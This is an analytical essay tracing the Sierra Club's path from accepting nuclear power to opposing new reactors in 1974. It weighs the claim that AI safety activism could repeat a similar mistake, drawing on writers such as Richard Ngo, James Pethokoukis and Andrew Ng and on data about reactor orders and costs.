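# The Sierra Club's 1974 turn against nuclear power as a warning for AI safety activism

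## How the Sierra Club came to oppose nuclear power

The Sierra Club is an American conservation group, founded in 1892, that became a national political force in the 1960s. In January 1974 its board of directors voted to oppose new nuclear reactors, after years of accepting them. Writers who want faster technological progress often treat environmentalist opposition to nuclear power as a harmful mistake, and some warn that AI safety advocacy could do similar harm. AI safety advocacy is public and political campaigning to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including calls for rules or a pause. Some of the criticism comes from progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who study how technological and economic progress happens and want more of it. A recurring worry is lock-in, the persistence of a position after the original reasons for it have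 weakened or changed.

### Reactors instead of dams

A fission reactor makes electricity from the heat released when heavy atoms such as uranium split. For conservationists in the 1950s, its main advantage over a hydroelectric dam was that it didn't require flooding a canyon. The Club spent much of that decade fighting a dam at Echo Park, in Dinosaur National Monument, and its executive director, David Brower, argued that nuclear power could take the dam's place. According to *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992), the public understood little about the hazards of reactors, which looked clean compared with coal and oil.

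The first test of this attitude came at Bodega Head, a peninsula fifty miles north of San Francisco. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, set out to buy land there in 1958 and announced a 325-megawatt reactor in 1961. The Club's board wanted the headland for a state park and objected to the plant because it would spoil the view. David Pesonen, a young editor on the Club's staff, thought that arguments about scenery would never defeat PG&E and proposed attacking the reactor as unsafe, but the executive committee refused.

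Wellock gives several reasons. The Club's leaders were doctors, professors and lawyers who trusted experts, and the experts on reactors worked at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 1959 Club rule barred officers from impugning the motives of public officials, and the directors feared for the Club's tax exemption. Opposing reactors would also have been embarrassing, because the Club had recommended them. In January 1963 Harold Bradley, a former president, reminded Brower that they had both used the argument for reactors "fervently" against dams. He asked how it would sound in the next dam fight if the Club now called reactors dangerous. Brower replied only that the country should "give coal a good try first."

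In September 1963 the board confined its objection to power plants on ocean and lake shores of high scenic value. Pesonen had already quit to run his own campaign. His group brought in a geologist, who in August 1963 found an earthquake fault running through the hole PG&E had dug for the reactor, close to the San Andreas system. The AEC's staff eventually advised against the site, and PG&E gave it up in October 1964. The fault was real, and the US Geological Survey also judged the site unsuitable, though critics of antinuclear campaigning could cite what Doris Sloan, who organised the local opposition, later said of rousing people: "you use the most emotional issue you can find."

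### Diablo Canyon

PG&E still planned to triple its generating capacity in a decade, two-thirds of it nuclear (Schrepfer, 1992, *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*). It bought 1,121 acres of Nipomo Dunes, a habitat for rare plants on the coast of San Luis Obispo County. This time the company wanted conservationists' support before it started digging. William Siri, the Club's president and a biophysicist who studied radiation at the University of California, negotiated a trade in which PG&E would leave the dunes for a park if the Club accepted a reactor up the coast at Diablo Canyon.

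On 7 May 1966 the board agreed, by 9 votes to 1 with two abstentions. The Sierra Club Bulletin (1967) printed the terms: no harm to marine life, no high-voltage lines through part of nearby Lopez Canyon, and air pollution and radiation within licensed limits. Only two directors had seen the site. Siri and a local ally had described it as a "treeless slot", though Siri had only flown over that coast and the ally had never walked past the canyon's mouth. The canyon turned out to hold some of the largest coast live oaks on record. Wills (2000) writes in *Diablo Canyon, California* that promises of cheap electricity at first won over many county residents.

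Siri's case for the plant started with demand. In the 1967 Bulletin, he and the photographer Ansel Adams told members that electricity use was doubling every decade and existing sites were running out of room. Putting plants inland would waste water that California did not have. Diablo alone would evaporate more than 180,000 acre-feet a year in cooling towers there, and replacing that water would mean more dams. This repeated the Echo Park argument of ten years earlier. In a 1979 oral history, Siri said he expected a meltdown, a diversion of plutonium and an escape of waste somewhere in the world within twenty-five years, but added, "I think we will survive it very well." He classed reactors with dams, which also fail and kill people.

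Frederick Eissler, a Santa Barbara teacher who cast the lone vote against the deal, had worried about safety from the start. He wrote to Siri in 1965 about public health, low-level radiation and insurance, and he asked Brower whether he knew why PG&E wanted such a remote site and whether he had seen the evacuation plans. When Eissler wanted to send members an article on contamination from reactors, Siri high-handedly refused, saying few of them knew enough science to judge it. He also objected, more substantively, that the article discussed power stations but used data from submarine reactors and a plutonium factory.

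Brower had no settled view of nuclear power in May 1966. That September he told the board that more electricity would bring more industry and more people, and so destroy more of the environment, an argument that applied to any large power station. Over the next three years he grew more opposed to reactors themselves, partly through Eissler's influence and partly because he had long dreaded nuclear weapons. By the time he left the Club, he was coming to believe that atomic power demanded "an unattainable perfection of engineering and operation", along with freedom from sabotage and war.

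Historians disagree about how far the Diablo fight was about nuclear power. Schrepfer objects to those who treat it as a quarrel over tactics, and argues that reactors and economic growth were central to it. She is probably right about Eissler and Brower. But the dissenters' own appeal to members in February 1967, which both men signed, discusses oaks, tide pools, hot water discharged into the sea, and the folly of trading one landscape for another, and doesn't mention radiation or accidents. The dissenters had only two pages, though, and their readers, according to Wellock, cared little about reactor safety.

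The board reworded the ballot question to open with saving the dunes, and in April 1967 the members backed the board by 11,341 to 5,225. Schrepfer reads the result as a vote for the board's authority more than for the plant, which is how the press had presented it. Brower's allies won a majority of the board in 1968, and that December the new majority resolved to oppose the plant and asked members to endorse the change. In April 1969 the members refused and rejected Brower's slate of candidates, both by about three to one. The defeat was also partly about money, since Brower had spent freely and without permission. He resigned in May and founded Friends of the Earth. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for shutting down all reactors and for a moratorium, meaning a halt to new construction for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

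### What changed between 1972 and 1974

After Brower left, the Club kept the policy Siri wanted. The directors voted twice in 1972 not to oppose nuclear power. That year Brower appeared as an ordinary member to urge support for Proposition 9, a California ballot measure that included a five-year nuclear moratorium, but the board took no position.

The board already thought some reactors' safety margins were too thin, though, fifteen months before it turned against new reactors. The Sierra Club's *Nuclear Power* page, which collects its resolutions, includes two from October 1972. One asked for lower limits on power and fuel temperature in water-cooled reactors until adequate safety research was complete. The other favoured repeal of the federal law that capped what the industry would owe after an accident.

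The first of those resolutions grew out of an argument about emergency core cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and circulating water carries that heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The emergency core cooling system is meant to flood or spray the core with fresh water before that happens. Nobody had ever tested such a system at full scale in working conditions, and the AEC relied on computer models instead.

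In the Sierra Club Bulletin (1973), Steve Whitney told members how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had handled doubts about the emergency cooling system for reactors. In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested the system on small laboratory models. Steam built up and kept the emergency water from reaching the fuel rods, which the computer codes had not predicted. The AEC then asked a contractor, Aerojet Nuclear, to review what was known. Aerojet listed 28 areas that needed more information, and in six of them no technique existed for getting it. By Whitney's account, the AEC division that promoted reactor development kept the review from the division that licensed plants. The AEC issued interim safety criteria in June 1971 anyway, and under pressure it opened public hearings on them in January 1972.

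*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants in the hearings as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor makers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. AEC employees made up the hearing board. The Sierra Club belonged to the coalition, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Harvard and MIT, provided the coalition's technical expertise. The most damaging testimony came from inside the nuclear establishment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote of his "basic distrust" of the computer codes where no full-scale experiment had checked them. Phillip Rittenhouse, a safety expert at Oak Ridge, said that 28 colleagues shared his reservations.

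By contrast, Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, held that simulations, checked against a range of experiments, gave assurance that the equipment would cope. A later technical review, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975), took a position between the two. It found signs that the AEC's criteria were conservative overall, but judged the data "not adequate to demonstrate convincingly" that they were conservative for the whole system working together. That seems a fair summary of what was known in 1973. The Idaho tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, but the AEC had been telling the public that it would work, on evidence that many of its own specialists thought too weak. Friends of the Earth and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued over the issue, challenging the licensing of 20 plants, as the Environmental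 Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of 20 Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes.

On 24 November 1973 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that government geologists had found a fault in the seabed about two and a half miles from the Diablo Canyon reactors. The designers had thought the nearest major fault was twenty miles away. Geologists judged the Hosgri Fault, as it became known, capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, but PG&E had designed the plant for 6.75. The company had already spent $650 million, and the first reactor was three-quarters complete. Friends of the Earth alleged that oil geologists had mapped ninety miles of the fault by 1969 and that PG&E's chief geologist knew of it in 1971. Whether or not this was true, the Club had now seen PG&E choose two coastal sites for reactors and miss a dangerous fault at both, and the Club had formally approved the second site.

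### The resolution of January 1974

Even so, the change was not certain. The Club's Energy Policy Committee, on which Siri sat, reported that every form of energy harms the environment and advised the board against supporting a moratorium. Brower, who took part in the debate, called it a moral issue and doubted that social and political systems could handle nuclear power. The board sided with Brower. Laurence Moss, the Club's president and a nuclear engineer, abstained.

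The Sierra Club Bulletin (1974) printed the result. The Club now opposed "the licensing, construction and operation of new nuclear reactors" that used fission, until three conditions held:

- (a) Governments, at home and around the world, had to have adequate policies "to curb energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth."
- (b) Someone had to resolve the significant safety problems in running reactors, in disposing of spent fuel, and in the possible diversion of material that could go into weapons.
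- (c) Regulators had to be in place who could guarantee that the first two conditions were being met.

Clause (b) follows directly from the cooling hearings and the worries about waste. A reactor builder could in principle satisfy it with better engineering and tests, but could do nothing about clause (a), which (c) then required a regulator to guarantee. A board that only wanted the cooling systems proven first would not have written the resolution this way. The timing may partly explain (a), since this was the winter of the oil shortage and President Nixon too was asking Americans to use less energy. But he was not asking for less economic growth. That idea had a longer history in the Club, and Brower had put it to the directors in 1966.

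Schrepfer attributes the vote to the hearings and the Hosgri Fault. These explain its timing, since nothing else on record changed as much between October 1972 and January 1974, but they do not explain clause (a). The fairest reading is that new safety evidence persuaded a board that already had doubts about growth, and the directors then wrote both concerns into the policy.

The resolution was also narrower than its reputation might suggest. It applied only to "new" reactors, and the Club did not ask for the closure of plants already running or under construction. Even the Club's acceptance of Diablo Canyon, the plant beside the fault, stayed in force. The directors agreed that research reactors were exempt. At the same meeting they urged Congress to spend at least $2 billion a year on energy research for five years, with nuclear safety and nuclear waste among the priorities. They also set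 long lists of conditions for offshore oil and oil shale, so reactors were one of several new energy sources the board wanted to hold back.

Sources disagree about the date of the board meeting. Schrepfer cites board minutes of 12–13 January 1974, while the Sierra Club policy page gives "December 12-13, 1974". January is right, because the February 1974 issue of the Bulletin carried the text and dated the meeting to January 12 and 13. The website's "December" looks like a mistake for "January".

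### From conditions to phase-out

The Club next campaigned to put such conditions into state law. Proposition 15, on the California ballot in June 1976, would have allowed new reactors only if the industry gave up its cap on accident liability, tests of similar equipment showed that the safety systems worked, and there was a satisfactory way to store waste. Two-thirds of the state legislature would have had to agree that the last two conditions were met. If any condition was not met, the state would also have phased out existing plants. The Club's board urged a yes vote.

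Ronald Doctor, Jim Harding and John Holdren argued for the proposition in the Sierra Club Bulletin of May 1976. They denied that it was a vote for or against nuclear power, and said that it moved the decision from a distant federal agency to elected representatives. Opponents called it a shutdown in disguise. The two-thirds requirement gave that charge some merit, and Doctor, Harding and Holdren conceded that plants would close if the industry could not get insurance or prove its case. Their more interesting argument challenged Siri's old premise about demand. Utilities said California needed 22,000 megawatts of new capacity between 1975 and 1984. Doctor estimated that with moderate conservation measures the state would need 3,300, and could do without new reactors or new large coal plants. Voters rejected the proposition.

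Club members were easier to persuade. In a survey they supported the board's position by 69 to 27 percent, which the Bulletin took as a sign of "serious thoughtful concern" and not of radical opposition. Schrepfer mentions the survey alongside the 1976 campaign, but her source is the Bulletin for March/April 1979, so members may have answered well after the ballot, though almost certainly before the accident at Three Mile Island. As she reports it, they endorsed letting existing plants run and building no more until there were solutions for waste, reactor safety and sabotage. This version of the position did not mention economic growth, so the survey is good evidence that members shared the board's safety concerns but no evidence that they supported clause (a).

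At the end of March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted, which shook public confidence across the country. When the board met on 5–6 May, it opposed a licence for Diablo Canyon, a site it had accepted thirteen years earlier. It also passed a much stricter general resolution, which declared: "The possibility of human failure dooms the nuclear fuel cycle to unacceptable risks." The resolution called for the phased closure of operating commercial reactors. The 1974 resolution remained club policy with its conditions, but the new one set no conditions, and the directors now objected to human error, which no test of a cooling system could remove.

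## The case that AI safety advocates could repeat the mistake

The Sierra Club still opposes nuclear power. Its critics say that this opposition, and the wider movement behind it, left the United States burning coal and gas that reactors could have replaced. Few of those who apply the lesson to AI set the argument out in full, but at its strongest it has five premises:

1. Nuclear power was safer and cleaner than the fuels that took its place.
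2. Opposition made reactors slower and more expensive to build.
3. The opposition lasted longer than the reasons for it.
4. It harmed its supporters' own cause, the protection of the environment.
5. AI safety advocacy has the features that led environmentalists into this mistake.

The argument depends on the claim that opponents held reactors back. If rising costs or falling demand would have stopped construction anyway, the campaigners did little harm and there is no mistake to repeat. The argument does not need the claim about lock-in, because a bad policy can do plenty of damage even if it lasts only ten years.

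Paul Lorenzini, a co-founder of the reactor company NuScale Power, gives the fullest historical version of the argument in *Nuclear power: How environmentalism lost its way* (2016), though he does not mention AI. Citing the board's minutes, he reports that the directors passed the 1974 resolution by 9 votes to 4. The two scientists on the board voted against it because they expected more environmental damage from coal, and Lorenzini says this happened. If so, the harm was foreseeable at the time. He traces the opposition to a distrust of science and large institutions that spread in the 1960s, and to writers such as the economist E. F. Schumacher, who considered coal smoke a minor problem compared with radiation. By 2016, in his view, new environmentalists were adopting the position by rote. Lorenzini had a commercial interest in nuclear power, but that has no bearing on the vote count.

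The Club's recent record somewhat supports the charge of lock-in. The Sierra Club amended its policy in 2016, and the current text no longer includes the condition about economic growth but still opposes new reactors. Generation Atomic's *Open Letter to the Sierra Club regarding nuclear energy* (2021) asked for a reassessment and pointed out that the Club had changed its mind before. In a draft resolution, the Sierra Club (2024) instead dismissed as "unfounded" the claim that small modular reactors and other new designs would solve the old problems, and the board readopted its policy that May. Critics can fairly say that the Club dropped one of its original reasons without changing its conclusion. But the remaining conditions concern accidents, waste and weapons, so critics also need to show that these conditions have been met.

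### Richard Ngo's version

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, directed the warning at his own side in a 2024 talk in Boston. His audience was effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. Ngo divided the history of AI safety into three periods. From about 2005 to 2013, a few people worked out the main ideas. Then they founded organisations and raised money. Now the AI safety movement influences governments, and he thought this called for different habits. He argued that a start-up that fails just goes bust, but a movement that shapes regulation can do enormous harm, so it can no longer aim for a big effect and assume it will be good.

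His example of a movement that reached this scale and did badly was environmentalism in general, not the Sierra Club specifically. He claimed that it caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He also blamed it for obstructing clean energy through environmental law, and for opposing geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet), new housing and golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He credited it with steering money into solar power, and told his listeners to take his claims at about 80 percent of their stated strength.

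It is defensible to say that opposition to reactors made climate change worse than it had to be, but stronger claims are harder to defend. People were burning fossil fuels on a large scale long before the first reactor, and much of the burning since then has been in vehicles, factories and countries where American campaigners had little influence.

Ngo then listed ways in which AI safety could go wrong on a similar scale:

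- It could greatly speed up AI development, which many in the movement want to slow.
- Blocking open-source models could hold back interpretability, the study of how AI systems work on the inside.
- Putting control of AI into few hands could set the stage for an AI system to take over.
- The wrong rules for AI companies could become an obstacle to safety techniques.
- Safety laws could add so much bureaucracy that Europe, for instance, drops out of AI development.
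- The movement could affect relations between the United States and China, and not clearly for the better.
- It could make AI products annoying to use.

The items on Ngo's list about interpretability and safety techniques come closest to the nuclear case, because the AI safety movement would be obstructing a remedy for the problem it worries about. Lost European start-ups and annoying products would harm other people. Speeding up AI has no nuclear counterpart, since nobody accuses the Sierra Club of causing more reactors to be built. Ngo presented the list as a future he could imagine and did not try to show that much of it was already happening.

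As part of his remedy, he wanted sensitive decisions to be made by people who do the right things for the right reasons, rather than by guilt-ridden people with a sense of heroic responsibility. He also urged the movement to stay more truthful than most political actors, and planned to pay around $2,000 to $5,000 for good written accounts of what the movement could have done better.

The rest of Ngo's remedy was political. He wanted more thinking, grounded in history, about the large forces that shape societies. He saw one camp that fears AI will let small groups do terrible damage and so wants central control, and another that fears central control and wants openness. He argued that rules for AI need checks and balances that both camps can trust, somewhat like those in the US Constitution, and that an agency with a simple veto over new systems would not be enough. He also wanted people to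 explore how governments could use AI, perhaps as a source of neutral opinion in political disputes. He called these answers tentative. They might well produce better rules, but a campaigner could not use them to tell in advance whether a particular demand is the equivalent of blocking a reactor.

Ngo had been more specific about the danger in 2023, during a debate over whether to pause AI development. He hoped that AI safety would be the community that knew most about the newest systems, that curiosity would draw talented researchers to it, and that it would have plenty of competent people to staff institutions when the public demanded regulation. He feared that it would come to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating experts, exaggerating the risks of existing models to win support, and treating paying for ChatGPT as a moral failing. In that future, its members would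 end up blocking useful safety work, such as interpretability or research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, because it might also speed up AI or help someone misuse it. The resulting laws would have many loopholes.

He said he had caricatured both futures and that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He also disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, which a pause would have restricted. Still, unlike the bare comparison, this version includes a way for lock-in to happen. A movement that drives away people who understand a technology will find it harder to notice when its fears are out of date. The Sierra Club fits this only loosely. Siri, the biophysicist, left the board in 1974, the year he lost the argument over reactors, but there is no evidence that he left because of it, and the Club's president at the time was a nuclear engineer.

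In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considers restrictions on AI that have no fixed, predictable end date, even if they eventually end. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, the computation that produces new models. The 1974 resolution also had no end date, though it did set conditions.

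### The progress writers

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, makes the most direct connection to the Sierra Club. In *The axis of US decline* (2026), he argues that the same activists now oppose nuclear power, AI and AI data centres. The three are now closely linked because technology companies want reactors to power their data centres. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is due to restart to supply Microsoft, and Amazon has invested more than $300 million in the reactor company X-energy. Pethokoukis suspects that some activists welcome the fight over data centres as a new way to attack the nuclear revival.

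As evidence he quotes a statement that the Club "remains unequivocally opposed to nuclear energy." The statement is probably at least about ten years old, since it describes nuclear plants as having operated for less than 60 years, but the 2024 vote shows that the Club still holds this position. His evidence on AI is weaker. He says that the Club's page on data centres contains almost nothing but worries, but listing worries falls far short of demanding a moratorium, and he concedes that the Club did not sign a letter in which some two hundred environmental groups demanded a halt to new data centres. To show what was lost by opposing nuclear power, he imagines that the country had carried out a 1960s plan for a thousand reactors by 2000, and offers a timeline of the results that he had the chatbot Claude write. The timeline illustrates his hopes but is not evidence of what would have happened.

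Pethokoukis writes mostly about environmental groups and local worries over water and electricity, whereas Ngo writes about people who fear catastrophe from AI itself. Pethokoukis mentions fears that AI is an existential threat only in passing, among public worries he calls "mostly unfounded." If he is right, we learn something about the Sierra Club's attitude to technology but very little about AI safety advocates.

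From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* calls AI safety advocates who want to slow or stop AI research a "dangerous fringe". It compares them to the "nuclear Doomers" whose protests, it says, led Congress to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974. The essay describes the NRC as a de facto ban on nuclear energy for 50 years. This is false, since the NRC gave Diablo Canyon a full-power licence in 1984, as Schrepfer records. The essay also leaves out that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which was a good reason to replace it.

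Jason Crawford, the founder of the progress-studies organisation The Roots of Progress, takes AI risk seriously. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* (2023), he criticises both effective altruism and effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He likes the accelerationists' ambition but finds little behind it except "memes and vibes." He argues that safety is a part of progress, and that people achieve it through good engineering and sound governance. He rejects blind optimism, partly because he thinks the public is afraid of technology and would never accept it, but mainly because he considers safety from catastrophe one of the best things about a good future.

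Crawford does share one of Ngo's worries. He wrote that a philosophy meant to prevent future catastrophes seemed to be creating its own in the present. OpenAI's board had just briefly removed its chief executive, a decision he attributed to fears about AI safety. The fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder claimed to be acting on effective altruist principles, had come a year earlier. Crawford later added that he might have misread the events at OpenAI, and that the essay was not a case against concern about existential risk. But in a list of links in the same newsletter, he quoted a complaint that "we're being asked to stop a major technology based on pseudo-science" and said that it summed up his view of calls to slow or pause AI. He does not bring the history of nuclear power into the essay, so his case against a pause depends entirely on the evidence about AI.

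### Whom to blame

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames oil companies rather than the Sierra Club for public fear of nuclear energy. He asserts, without arguing for it, that they worked for years to spread this fear, and that it stifled reactor building, causing millions of premature deaths from air pollution and a massive increase in carbon dioxide emissions.

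Ng is mainly concerned with how groups choose their arguments. He describes a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to alarm people about AI. Warnings of human extinction largely failed. Warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He objects to organisations that pick whatever message will turn the public against AI, and to big AI companies that stress its dangers to block free open-source competitors. He supports a White House proposal to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development.

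The Washington Examiner opinion article *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames bureaucrats for nuclear power's decline. It quotes a claim that regulation raised the cost of atomic energy ninefold and that the United States then approved no new plant for 30 years. It therefore concludes that Congress should reject bills for a moratorium on new data centres, arguing that a moratorium would do nothing to stop China. Despite the headline, its history of nuclear power hardly mentions the people who opposed it.

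The table shows how much of the argument each writer makes.

| Writer | Nuclear power was safer or cleaner | Opponents held it back | Their stance outlived its reasons | They harmed their own cause | Applies the lesson to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ngo | Implied | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as a risk |
| Pethokoukis | Implied | Implied | Implied | No | Yes |
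| From the New World | Implied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ng | Yes | Blames oil companies | No | No | Yes |
| Washington Examiner | No | Blames regulators | No | No | Yes |

Nobody in the table who discusses AI makes the whole argument, and the differences over blame affect what anyone should do now. If environmentalists did the damage, AI safety campaigners need the lesson most. They should check whether their demands obstruct their own goal, and keep listening to people who build the technology. If oil companies did it, people should examine who profits from a scare, and a sincere campaigner is at worst being used by someone else. Ng applies that test to AI companies that talk up danger, but it applies equally to those that would profit from weaker rules.

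Later in the same talk, Ngo also blames regulators, saying that America's failure to get abundant nuclear power was a regulatory problem and not a technical one. He singles out the standard that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which in his view means making reactors safer at almost any price. If the problem was the design of the rules, a movement can campaign for regulation without doing much harm, as long as the regulator has to weigh each rule's costs against the harm it prevents.

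Pethokoukis also blames the accident at Three Mile Island, which he calls "pretty much the final nail in the coffin" for the expansion of American nuclear energy. If he is right, preventing the accident was the best thing anyone could have done for the industry in the 1970s, which is an argument for safety work.

### The McCloskey memo

Michael McCloskey was the Sierra Club's executive director from 1969 to 1985, according to the introduction to *McCloskey taking over* (McCloskey, 2005), an excerpt from his memoir. Critics say he wrote in a 1974 memo that a campaign on the hazards of nuclear power would supply a "rationale for increasing regulation". If genuine, the memo would tie the campaigners to the regulators, and it could be read as showing that the Club was using safety as a pretext for making reactors expensive.

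Searches for the memo's wording found no archival or scholarly source, and no later quotation that cites one. For the January 1974 vote, Schrepfer cites the board's minutes and an article by McCloskey in that February's Bulletin, but no memo. Power Line's *How the Greens Are Killing "Green" Energy* (2016), a blog post that mostly excerpts an essay by the pro-nuclear campaigner Michael Shellenberger, says McCloskey called coal a "bridge fuel" in the move from nuclear power to renewables. The post does not contain the memo, and it is unreliable about the Club, since it calls William Siri "David Siri" and wrongly identifies him as executive director.

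Shellenberger's charge in those extracts resembles Ng's complaint about AI campaigners. Shellenberger says activists wanted to stop economic growth, found that the public disliked the idea, and switched to frightening people about radiation. The 1974 resolution fits this theory poorly, because the Club printed its objection to "unnecessary economic growth" in its own magazine, ahead of the safety conditions. If the memo is authentic, it shows that the Club's director also saw regulation as a useful weapon, but not that the tactic worked. Until someone produces the original, the memo should not count as evidence of what the Club intended.

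## Whether the opposition did the damage, and whether it lasted

Later evidence about coal makes the Sierra Club directors' 1974 decision look bad, whatever their intentions. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of countries that turned away from nuclear power, uses estimates that coal causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, natural gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. Air pollution accounts for most of the difference. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. But the directors did not have these figures, so it is fairer to judge them on what they could have known.

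### The judgment of 1974

American reactors had a short record. At the end of 1973, 42 of them held full-power licences, and 15 of those licences were less than a year old, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. A few good years could not show that serious accidents were rare. The untested cooling systems and the two faults PG&E had missed gave more reason for caution.

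Official reassurances were unreliable too. A strongly pro-nuclear essay in American Affairs recounts that the AEC covered up the meltdown of an experimental reactor in Idaho in 1955. In 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Herbert Kouts, the head of the agency's reactor safety division, told the Associated Press that preliminary results suggested there would "never be a major accident in a nuclear power plant."

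Some eminent scientists shared the Club's doubts. *Three Harvard Scientists Lead Call to Stop Nuclear Reactors* (Witkin, 1975) reported that the chemist George Kistiakowsky and the biologist John Edsall were among the sponsors of a declaration asking for a "drastic reduction" in reactor building.

The Club's reasoning was weaker on coal. Its resolution judged reactors against a safety standard and didn't compare them with the plants utilities would build instead, though the two scientists on the board had raised this objection. Supporters of the Club's position had an answer by 1976, when Doctor, Harding and Holdren argued in the Sierra Club Bulletin that solar heating and better appliances, lighting and cooling could hold growth in California's electricity use to about 3 percent a year, against the 5 to 6 percent the industry projected. The state could then build fewer nuclear and coal plants.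 The forecast was reasonable, but the Club had committed to opposing new reactors whether or not the savings arrived.

Climate change seems to have played little part in the Club's decision. The 1974 resolution does not mention it, and the case in the Bulletin rested on safety, cost, demand and who should decide. But specialists were already considering it. The Institute for Energy Analysis' *Economic and environmental implications of a U. S. nuclear moratorium, 1985--2010* examined a ban on starting new reactors after 1980, and listed possible climate change from carbon dioxide among the environmental effects, along with mining accidents and the health effects of coal. Critics who blame the 1974 board for carbon emissions are therefore relying mostly on hindsight, unlike those who blame it for air pollution.

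Given the evidence at the time, it was reasonable to demand tests before building more reactors, but harder to justify opposing every new reactor without asking what would replace it.

### Why the orders stopped

Utilities ordered more reactors in 1973 than in any other year, and almost none two years later. These are the Energy Information Administration's counts:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
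|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

The American Affairs essay reports 80 cancellations from 1974 to 1978, while the government's table lists 46. The two figures may cover different things, since utilities often announced plants before they ordered a reactor.

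The decline began before the Three Mile Island accident. The table shows that orders had collapsed four years earlier, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They don't deny that safety fears turned the public against new plants, but they point out that the industry was already in economic trouble. Many people nevertheless date the decline to the accident. Koomey collects examples of this belief in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024) still argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

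The accident still did harm. Before it, polls found about 60 percent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 30 percent against. Immediately afterwards the two sides were about even. Utilities placed no orders between 1979 and 2003, and cancelled another 71 reactors. They would surely have cancelled some of those anyway, because demand for them had disappeared.

The Club's resolution is an even less likely cause of the collapse. Utilities ordered 28 reactors in the year the board passed it, and the trouble began only in the second half of that year. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes an official report on the industry in 1974, which said that utilities had deferred about half of all nuclear projects in those months because of "worsening financial conditions" and lower forecasts of demand. The report lacked hindsight, but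 it was written before the later argument about environmentalists and so could not have been influenced by it.

According to American Affairs, electricity use grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 2.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Use doubles in about ten years at the earlier rate, as Siri had told Club members it would, but takes more than thirty years at the later one. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting the faster growth to continue had ordered too many.

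High interest rates made the problem worse because most of the cost of nuclear power comes before a plant sells any electricity. A dollar borrowed at 5 percent for five years grows into a debt of $1.28. At 10 percent for ten years, it becomes $2.59. A construction delay therefore cost far more in the late 1970s than it would have in the early 1960s, whether it came from a lawsuit, a new rule or a bad weld.

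Manufacturers had also made mistakes. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants below cost, losing around $1 billion between them, and the low prices set off a rush of orders that the supply of parts and skilled workers could not meet. The two companies then scaled up their designs without building prototypes. In 1973 the AEC capped new reactors at 1,100 megawatts so that engineers could catch up.

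### Regulation and construction costs

Regulation is the most disputed cause. AI Impacts reports that reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. It attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, above all rules that changed during construction. American Affairs says that by 1978 the NRC was adding 1.3 new requirements per working day.

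The ninefold figure cannot show how much of the increase the NRC caused, because much else changed between the two periods, including the size of the reactors and the experience of the firms building them. Comparisons between countries help a little. AI Impacts uses overnight construction costs, which exclude interest. These rose in most countries after 1970, but not in South Korea, which builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. High costs are therefore not inherent in the technology, though South Korea differs from the United States in more than its regulations.

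Two studies from the period show the economics of nuclear power changing. *The economic costs of a nuclear moratorium* (Kopelman and Nesbitt, 1977) found that power from existing reactors cost less on average than power from fossil fuels, and warned that pressure for more regulation might make nuclear power unavailable. *Air Quality Implications of a Nuclear Moratorium* (Bopp, Loose and colleagues, 1981) reported that cheap coal and rising reactor costs had eroded nuclear power's once-large advantage. The findings are compatible because a utility choosing its next plant considers the cost of a new reactor, not the average cost of existing ones.

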